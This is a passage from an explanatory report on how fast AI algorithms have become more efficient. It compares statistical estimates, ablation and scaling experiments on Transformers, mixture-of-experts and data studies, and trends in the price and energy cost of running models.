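| MIRI (Scher), catch-up | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI (Ho), best guess | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

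Ho's best guess includes the later stages of training, which the 2024 study left out. Data on those stages are scarce, although evidence from early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, suggests large gains. Ho says the guess might change from day to day.

The main argument for a rate of several times a year is that studies using different approaches have repeatedly found one. Ho doubts that this is a coincidence. But the approaches are less independent than they seem, because several of the studies use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and all of them compare models whose developers differed in skill as well as budget. If those estimates or comparisons are biased, the studies could agree on a rate that is wrong.

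Ho also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with GPT-3, released in 2020. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this, Ho calculates an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. One pair of models isn't enough to establish the rate, and part of the gain may come from distillation, but the comparison doesn't require extrapolating to amounts of compute that nobody used.

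New algorithms alone are unlikely to explain a rate of 10× a year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. DeepSeek-V3 has a more efficient design, but both models are Transformers, and their designs don't seem different enough to explain such a large gain. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, and that some of it appears only at large scale. The statistical studies can't separate these sources. The 2024 study attributed nearly all of its algorithmic gain to better use of data, but Ho says that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse this result.

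### Faster than chips, but perhaps not faster than compute

People often cite these studies as evidence that algorithms have improved faster than chips, and also that algorithms have contributed more than compute. The 2024 study supports the first claim but contradicts the second. Over the nine years it extrapolates, Moore's law would have made chips only about 23 times better, far less than the gain from algorithms. But developers also bought far more chips, so total training compute grew faster than algorithms improved.

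The next table compares several rates of algorithmic progress with two growth rates from Epoch AI's records: about 1.4× a year for computation per dollar and about 5× a year for the training compute of leading language models.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Log share compared with better chips (1.4×) | Log share compared with all training compute (5×) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 67% | 30% |
| 3× | 77% | 41% |
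| 6× | 84% | 53% |
| 10× | 87% | 59% |
| 50× | 92% | 71% |

Algorithms improved faster than chips at every value in Ho's 80% interval, and only a correction about as large as Whitfill's ninefold one would reverse that. It is much less certain that algorithms improved faster than total compute grew, because they would have had to improve by more than 5× a year, and the central estimates fall on both sides of that figure.

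Using catch-up rates in the last column would be a mistake, because they apply to followers, while the 5× is compute growth at the leading developers. A follower rate of 16× or 60× is compatible with a much lower rate for the leaders.

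## Training experiments that add or remove one improvement at a time

Whitfill objected to the statistical studies because developers with better methods often have different budgets too. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the models themselves. In an ablation experiment, they take a complete training recipe, remove or replace one part, and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. In a scaling experiment, they train models with each recipe using several amounts of compute, fit a curve to the results, and check whether the compute savings change as the models get bigger.

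In both kinds of experiment, the researchers know how much compute each run used and can train every model on the same text, so they don't have to guess whether a low loss came from a better design or a more skilful team. But the experiments are expensive. Academic researchers can usually afford to train only tiny models, so they have to extrapolate a long way to say anything about the models people use.

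### Single changes to a small Transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. They started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. They replaced one modern feature at a time with an older equivalent and retuned the learning rate (the size of the corrections to the weights). They then compared how much compute each version took to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones.

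| Part of the recipe | Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Function applied inside each unit | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| How the model tracks word order | sinusoidal to rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| How the learning rate changes during training | any older schedule to a newer one | under 1.05× |
| Where the model rescales its internal values | after each step to before it | 1.87× |
| How it rescales them | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
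| Method of correcting the weights | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that papers proposing an innovation tend to report larger gains than later papers that only use it for comparison.

The gains also don't multiply as the effective-compute identity assumes. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts that the modern Transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably work worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one part at a time therefore makes each part look more important than it was when engineers first added it.

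Most of the apparent overlap between the gains from four changes made since the first Transformers comes from comparing two kinds of measurement. Multiplying the changes' separate effects, measured in individual training runs, predicts that reverting all four would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55. Curves fitted to models of many sizes give a factor of only 1.33 for the combined change, but individual runs give 2.7.

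After adding other papers' estimates for innovations they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total algorithmic gain at this small scale to be about 20× in ten years. Chips improved about 32× over the same period. For very small models, algorithms and chips therefore seem to have contributed about equally, with chips slightly ahead, whereas the statistical studies found that algorithms had improved much faster than chips.

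### Why the Transformer's advantage grows with compute

A scaling law can show how one switch of method gives different gains at different scales. Call the part of the loss that a better model could still remove the excess loss. Suppose it falls with compute C as a × C^(−α) under the old method and as a′ × C^(−α′) under the new one. The new method matches the old one when it uses an amount of compute C′ for which

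**a′ × C′^(−α′) = a × C^(−α)**

Solving for C′ gives (a′ ÷ a)^(1/α′) × C^(α/α′). The compute-equivalent gain is C ÷ C′, so

**gain = (a ÷ a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)**

If the exponents α and α′ are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows as compute increases.

In an invented example, the old method's excess loss is 30 × C^(−0.08) and the new method's is 60 × C^(−0.10). Then a ÷ a′ is ½, 1/α′ is 10 and the power of C is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the gain is C^0.2 ÷ 1,024. The new method is slightly worse than the old one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, almost 10 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and almost 100 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher who tested it only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would therefore reject it, despite its large gains at higher compute.

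Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between LSTMs and Transformers. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to about 20 million on the same web text, using eight V100 GPUs for three days. They then fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, assuming that no model could reach a loss below 1.9. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. A Transformer with older parts had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the increase came from switching to the Transformer rather than from its newer parts. Replacing SGD with AdamW hardly affected the exponent.

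With the fitted values, the formula gives the Transformer's advantage at different scales. That advantage depends on whether the stated budget is the LSTM's or the Transformer's.

| Budget (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the Transformer has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7× | 15× |
| 10¹⁷ | 14× | 37× |
| 10¹⁹ | 49× | 220× |
| 10²² | 340× | 3,200× |

The columns differ because they compare different pairs of models. An LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP is only as good as a Transformer trained with 1/340 as much compute. A Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP is much better than both of these models, and an LSTM would need 3,200 times as much compute to match it. Only the first two rows are close to the scale of the experiments.

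### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The second scale-dependent improvement is a better way to divide training compute between model size and the amount of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers use extra compute mostly to build bigger models. In 2022 a team led by Jordan Hoffmann repeated the analysis with larger models and more careful training. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they concluded that model size and text should grow at the same rate. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-weight Gopher but four times as much text, and Chinchilla performed better. Later researchers traced the 2020 study's error partly to its small models and partly to weights it had left out of its count.

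Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it. They assumed the Chinchilla scaling law was correct and estimated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. With 10²³ FLOP, a developer following that advice would train a model of about 220 billion weights on 75 billion tokens, while one following the Chinchilla law would train about 15 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Following the Chinchilla law, a developer could match the loss of the 220-billion-weight model with about a seventh of the compute.

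The correction hardly matters at smaller budgets. Their formula gives a gain of 1.1× at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.2× at 10²⁰, but 3.4× at 10²² and 18× at 10²⁴. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that nobody fixed the mistake for two years because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs. The calculation gives an upper limit on the benefit, since it assumes that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's formula exactly.

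### An extrapolated gain of 3,360-fold

Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to the compute of leading models in 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360× over the older LSTM methods. The switches to Transformers and to Chinchilla scaling make up 88% of that gain on a log scale, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930×, and the abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, still has that number.

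The total seems to treat the 2023 budget as the Transformer's, as in the right-hand column of the table above. The paper's formal definition uses the older method's budget, which would make the total roughly ten times smaller. Neither choice is wrong. The larger figure is the extra compute an LSTM would need to match a leading model of 2023, and the smaller one is the compute a developer would save by replacing an LSTM of that size with a Transformer.

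This gain would have been much smaller if training runs had not grown. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two figures from the first version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold when calculated at leading developers' growing compute budgets, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers may have developed methods that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed budget, they might have found different ones. The experiments test only the methods that researchers actually developed, so they can't show whether good algorithms in general tend to need a lot of compute.

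### How the reference changes the rate of progress

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year and changes only the budget, which grows at the rate of the largest training runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by 63% a year, even with no new inventions. Its gain over a slightly simpler Transformer that is less efficient by a constant factor of 2 wouldn't grow at all.

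This affects the statistical studies in the previous section. If budgets rise steadily and the fitted equation has a constant yearly rate, that rate includes at least part of the growing advantage of old inventions. The results then look like a steady stream of discoveries, even if there were only two large ones and a few small ones.

The growth measured against an LSTM is still a real saving, because training an LSTM to the same standard would take far more compute. An estimate of how much modern AI owes to algorithms invented since 2012 should include it. But an estimate of how quickly researchers are improving today's methods should compare new recipes with recent ones. A yearly rate isn't useful for either purpose unless it comes with the reference method used.

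### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by almost five orders of magnitude. The curves fit the data closely, and the statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but even a small change in slope has a very large effect over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they also let the loss vary, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

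The total is therefore too uncertain to confirm or refute the 22,000× estimate, which is within the first range. The 6.5× gap between 3,360 and 22,000 may come from better data, untested innovations, or error in either number. The claim that two changes dominate is much better supported, because it held in every version of the sensitivity test.

The Transformer's measured advantage still depends on how well the LSTM was tuned. Thousands of researchers have spent years finding good settings for Transformers, while few have tried to scale LSTMs, and even one setting can matter a lot. The standard LSTM recipe used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. Removing dropout cut the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take about eight times more compute, a factor as large as the Transformer's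 whole advantage at the smallest scale.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for better LSTMs by retuning the learning rate at each size and trying two layers instead of one, which made the results worse. But they can't rule out settings that would narrow the gap or even change its slope. Their test of SGD shows how much settings can matter. Researchers had long considered SGD a poor way to train Transformers, and it did perform very badly when each update used a batch of more than 128 text samples. With smaller batches and other recommended settings, its disadvantage fell to 1.67×.

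All the models also processed passages of only 128 tokens, much shorter than a modern system can handle. An important advantage of the Transformer is that it can connect words that are far apart, and rotary encoding was designed partly for longer texts. The experiments may therefore have understated the gains from both.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The 88% share also depends on the gain assumed for mixture-of-experts models, a popular design that the experiments left out. These models replace some large blocks of weights with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so a mixture-of-experts model can have many more weights for the same number of FLOP, though it still needs enough memory to hold them. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2× or less, based on other people's papers.

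Researchers who directly studied how mixture-of-experts models scale usually found that their efficiency gain over dense models grows with compute. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion weights. They fitted a law that predicts a gain of over 7× at 10²² FLOP when each token uses about 3% of the experts. To check this, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion weights for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion weights. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

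Other estimates vary a lot. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on an earlier model in the same series, gives an average gain of about 3×, also rising with compute. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) illustrates its results with a 40% saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1.7×. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) predicted 20× at the same budget, rising to more than 40× beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. Those predictions seem too high. The fit behind them puts the unavoidable part of the loss at 0.47, while most studies of similar text find 1.7 to 2.0, and the largest model in the study had only 3.7 billion weights.

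Much of the disagreement comes from how much text each model gets. An earlier study trained every model on 130 billion tokens and concluded that the advantage of mixtures disappears at large sizes. Krajewski and colleagues increased the amount of text with model size and got the opposite result. A reader commenting on MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* makes a similar point about the studies behind the 2× figure. The reader cites an experiment in which using one expert in 8 gave a 3× gain and using one in 32 gave 6×, but these gains required three and six times as many tokens per active weight, respectively. Researchers who give both designs the same ratio of text to active weights will miss part of the gain.

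The best-supported estimate for recent mixture-of-experts designs seems to be a gain that rises to about 7× at 10²² FLOP. If so, Gundlach and colleagues understated the importance of scale for models since 2023, as Forethought argues. Their total for 2023 is less affected because many mixture-of-experts improvements came later.

### Gains that shrink as models grow

Some improvements help more at one model size than at another. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added features to two small versions of GPT-2 and trained each for 50,000 steps. They expected normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention to help equally at any scale, but sparse attention and multi-query attention to help only in large models. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares part of the attention calculation to save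 memory.

| Change | Gain with about 50 million weights | Gain with about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| These three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the first group works regardless of scale. It helped both models, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so assuming the same gain for a model a thousand times larger would be risky. FlashAttention saved almost no FLOP, as its design would suggest, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes.

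Multiplying the three gains gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, only slightly above the measured totals, so these improvements overlapped little. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that improvements overlap may therefore depend on which improvements are tested and how.

The results for the two attention changes are hard to interpret. In the larger model, both reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's definition should mean a gain above 1×, but the reported gains are below 1×. The runs were also short, at 50,000 steps, while a full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000 to finish learning. A feature that speeds up early training can look better in a short run than it would at the end of a full one.

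### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so they could not measure the effect of better data. Loss is also a poor way to compare datasets, because a model's loss depends on how predictable the text is. A model trained on children's books would have a low loss on children's books and a high one on legal contracts.

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains much of the recent progress that people call algorithmic. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), whose design and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 (2023). Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes this almost entirely to training on more text that is closer to the tasks people test. Llama 2 would probably be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but few people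 care about that skill. On this view, part of the efficiency gain comes from no longer using compute to learn skills that nobody measures.

Millidge proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute each time. Patel and Han published a very similar experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a publicly documented recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which contains text that a trained classifier selected as useful. Patel and Han trained combinations of recipes and datasets with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

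At 10¹⁹ FLOP, their gains were 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes, or 1.51× and 1.24× a year respectively. On a log scale, data accounts for 66% of the product of the two.

However, Patel and Han also measured a gain of only 1.57× a year from changing both together. Over six years this is about 15×, a third of the 44× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, switching the data first credits data with 12× and leaves 1.25× for the recipes. Switching the recipes first credits them with 3.7× and leaves about 4× for data. Data's share of the gain therefore ranges from 52% to 92%, depending on the order. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That may be true of the scores, but the savings in compute evidently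 don't multiply.

The result is good evidence that data mattered more for small models on these tests. It is much weaker evidence about the largest models, for several reasons that Patel and Han themselves give. A small model can't learn much, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one may be able to learn from the rest as well. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Many changes to the recipes were also meant to keep very large training runs stable or to handle long texts, and neither benefit would appear in a small test.

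The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the tests contain mostly ordinary English prose. A test of programming might have reversed the order. Patel and Han also left out text written by paid experts or by other AI models, which many companies now use, so the total effect of data could be larger than they measured.

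*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses Nanochat, a small training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, as a rough check from outside the experiments. Nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. One plausible split of this 600-fold saving is 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from tuning the program to the chips and 8× from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show that the saving doesn't require a large algorithmic gain.

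### What "algorithmic progress" includes

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because it includes better data. Millidge would split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. But some advances belong to two of these categories. For example, a method that lets a model learn from its own successful answers is an algorithm that produces training data.

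Separating data improvements from algorithmic ones still helps, because data has its own costs. Millidge notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. The effective-compute identity counts only spending on computation. If a developer pays doctors and programmers to write better examples and the next model needs half as much compute, the identity would count this as a doubling of algorithmic efficiency that cost nothing.

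## Price and energy records of AI models in use

A developer pays for training once, but running a model costs money every time someone uses it. Companies publish what they charge to use their models, so prices are the easiest evidence to collect about efficiency in use. They are harder to interpret, because a price can fall for reasons unrelated to chips or algorithms.

### What a price includes

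AI companies usually charge by the token. Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 to produce them. A year later, its cost has fallen to $3, and it cuts its price to $5 because a rival has appeared. The price has halved, although the cost has fallen by only a quarter. A company may also sell below cost to win customers and cover the loss with investors' money.

Price per token can also be misleading because some models generate many more tokens per answer than others. A model priced at $10 per million tokens that answers in 1,000 tokens costs 1 cent per answer. A newer model priced at $2 per million tokens costs about 4 cents per answer if it generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning first.

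### About 3× a year after removing margins and hardware

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT, avoids the problem of longer answers by pricing a whole benchmark. They counted the tokens each model used on the test and multiplied them by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

**log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × date**

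where the logit is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near the top, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. The constant c gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score.

The main analysis leaves out any model that, at release, scored lower and cost more than an earlier model. Among the remaining models, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. The estimate for a programming test was 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32.

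To limit the effect of profit margins, they repeated the analysis with open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so if one host charges far more than the computation costs, another can undercut it. Finally, they divided the result by the yearly fall in hardware prices.

| Yearly fall in price for a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Good-value models, open and closed | 5.3× | 11.7× |
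| Good-value open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| The same, divided by hardware progress | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All open-weight models, divided by hardware progress | 0.85× | 1.9× |

The headline figure of about 3× a year for algorithms comes from the third row. On AIME, restricting the sample to open models removed a factor of 2.5, more than adjusting for hardware did, which suggests that competition mattered a lot. But the data can't rule out that closed models also improved faster.

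The main reason for caution is the last row, where the hardware-adjusted price on GPQA Diamond rose slightly without the restriction to good-value models. *The Price of Progress* suggests that developers of the other models were optimising for something else, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means that the 3× a year figure applies to good-value models and not to the typical model. Even for good-value models, the 90% intervals run from about 1.5× to 7× or 8×.

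The hardware figure affects the result less. The calculation divides by 1.43, which corresponds to a 30% yearly fall in cost, but the cited source's title gives a 30% rise in performance per dollar, or a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would raise the result to about 3.6×, and using Epoch AI's more recent figure of 49% a year would lower it to 3.1×.

### Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

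*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives a more dramatic example. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in cost. This example is far from typical, since a rate of 13-fold a year would have produced a 47-fold fall over 18 months. Costs fell less steadily on other tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, they changed little for a long period and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026).

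If chips deliver 49% more computation per dollar each year, hardware accounts for 16% of the 13-fold fall on a log scale (log 1.49 / log 13). That share may be too low, because Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew about 1.8 times as much as raw computing capacity in a year. If buyers paid nothing extra for that improvement, hardware would account for a factor of 2.6 a year, or 38% on a log scale. Even this generous estimate leaves a factor of about 5 a year for everything else.

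"Everything else" includes profit margins as well as algorithms. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Chips don't improve faster just because a score is new, so the faster early decline must have other causes. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. A reader commenting on their article asked how the trend would look if it included AI companies' losses, and expected it to be much flatter.

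### A slower fall across the whole market

Studies of the cheapest model are little guide to how prices change in general. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index from the list prices of hundreds of models and uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. Other reasonable choices about the benchmarks and their errors give central estimates of the annual fall between 29% and 59%.

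Averaging over the market explains only part of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold. Zhu also tracked the price per token of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, which fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. The levels used were the median and the top quarter of models on sale in January 2025, both below the best available. Prices seem to fall more slowly at modest levels of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

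Zhu's measure also does not account for how many tokens a model needs. Zhu tried to estimate the price per completed task but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen, and withdraws an earlier claim about it in the current version of the paper. The token counts all came from the summer of 2026, so they could not show whether models had started using fewer tokens over time.

The prices of models already on sale fell only 7% a year, and half of the total fall in prices came in two months, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. If sellers passed on the savings from better chips, the prices of old models should fall steadily as sellers replace their hardware. They barely fell, which suggests that new models, rather than new chips, are the reason for lower prices. However, sellers may have kept the savings from better chips, and Zhu had no data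 on discounts.

### How running a model becomes cheaper

Several techniques make a model cheaper to run by reducing the time the chip spends reading weights from memory. Suppose a hypothetical model has 60 gigabytes of weights and runs on a chip that reads 3,000 gigabytes a second and rents for $3 an hour. Each pass through the weights takes 20 milliseconds and produces one token, so one user gets 50 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost almost $17.

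Batching lets several users share each pass. With 50 users, the chip produces 2,500 tokens a second and the cost falls to 33 cents per million tokens. The chip does as much arithmetic per token as before, but in time when it would otherwise have been idle. The saving depends on having enough customers, so a service can become cheaper to run just by becoming popular. A study that divides prices by hardware progress would count this saving as algorithmic progress.

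Smaller models need less arithmetic and memory traffic. If better data, a better design or distillation makes a 15-gigabyte model as good as the 60-gigabyte one, each pass takes 5 milliseconds and the cost falls to about 8 cents. Smaller models catch up quickly. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less.

Sparse activation, as in mixture-of-experts models, saves a smaller share of memory traffic as the batch grows. If each token uses one expert in 16, a chip serving one user can skip 94% of the experts' weights, but with 50 users whose tokens choose experts at random, it will need about 96% of the experts on every pass. Developers get around this by spreading the experts over many chips and serving very large batches, which requires fast links between the chips. In *The Price of Progress*, mixture-of-experts models made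 up much of the best-value group of open models at medium and high prices, while dense models were better value at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, though, so other improvements may explain some of their advantage.

Caching stores results so that the chip doesn't have to calculate them again. If a model had to reprocess the whole text for every new token, a 1,000-token answer to a 1,000-token question would mean processing about 1.5 million tokens. With stored results it processes about 2,000. This kind of caching is old and explains little of the recent fall in prices. A newer kind keeps results between requests, such as those for a long document or a set of instructions. Providers typically charge about a tenth of the normal price for tokens they can reuse. Agents benefit most because they send nearly the same text again at every step.

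In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Suppose the small model guesses four tokens, each with an 80% chance of being accepted if the earlier ones were. Each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average, including one it generates itself. If each guess takes a twentieth as long as a pass of the large model, generation is 2.8 times faster. A suitable rule for accepting guesses keeps the quality of the output unchanged. Like FlashAttention, the method does extra arithmetic to save time on memory access, so it helps less when a large batch already keeps the chip busy.

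| Technique | Main saving | Best classified as |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model of equal quality | Arithmetic and memory traffic | Algorithm, including data |
| Sparse activation | Arithmetic | Algorithm; co-design when spread over many chips |
| Batching | Memory traffic per token | Software that makes fuller use of the chip |
| Caching | Repeated arithmetic | Algorithm that needs more memory |
| Speculative decoding | Time spent waiting for memory | Algorithm that depends on the chip's balance |
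| Shorter number formats | Arithmetic and memory traffic | Co-design |
| Faster memory and links | Time spent waiting | Hardware |

### Energy per answer

Energy records, unlike prices, are not affected by profit margins. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied models that run on personal computers and divided their accuracy on real-world questions by the power they drew. The ratio rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. *The Price of Progress* cites a 3.1-fold gain from the same study with hardware held fixed, which leaves about 1.7-fold for chips. On a log scale, models account for 68% of the improvement.

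*The Price of Progress* treats the 3.1-fold gain as similar to its own estimate, but the gain took about two years, or only 1.8-fold a year. The chip factor is about 1.3-fold a year, close to the 30–40% a year that Epoch AI's figures imply for leading AI chips.

Accuracy per watt is an unusual measure, however. A model that improves from 40% to 80% accuracy at the same power counts as twice as efficient, even if the old model could never have reached 80% with any amount of computation. The measure therefore probably understates progress on hard questions. It also leaves out time, so two systems with the same accuracy at 50 watts get the same score even if one takes ten times as long to answer and uses ten times the energy.

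*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), by Elsworth and colleagues at Google, reports that the median text prompt to the company's widely used Gemini assistant consumed 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a 10-watt lamp uses in a minute and a half. This total includes idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling, with AI chips accounting for a little over half. Energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. Google attributed a factor of 23 to changes in its models and 1.4 to fuller use of its machines. Together these give a factor of about 32, which leaves almost none of that year's reduction to be explained by new hardware.

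This is strong evidence that software can reduce energy use very quickly, but the 33-fold figure is a poor guide to the normal rate of progress. Google measured the median prompt at each date, not a fixed set of questions at a fixed quality. If it moved most users to a smaller model, or if people began to ask simpler questions, the median would fall without a 33-fold drop in the energy needed for any given task. A single year can also include a one-time change, such as replacing an inefficient early model.

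### The rising cost of the best result

While a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, the best available performance can become more expensive. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. These rates are based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the direction is clear. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

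Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond among the good-value models improved only about half as fast. The difference was smaller on the maths and programming tests, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising the cost of running the model.

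## AI companies' own records of training compute and model quality

Researchers need to know how much compute each model used to divide the gains from training between compute and algorithms, but outsiders have mostly had to guess. The companies have the exact figures. They can also use the same private text to test every model they have trained, which lets them compare models trained years apart without relying on benchmarks that soon become too easy. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published part of these records.

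### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss was measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which has never been public, so the models should not have seen it in training. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

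The chart gives the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens. A loss of 0.99 therefore means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.761 means 47%.

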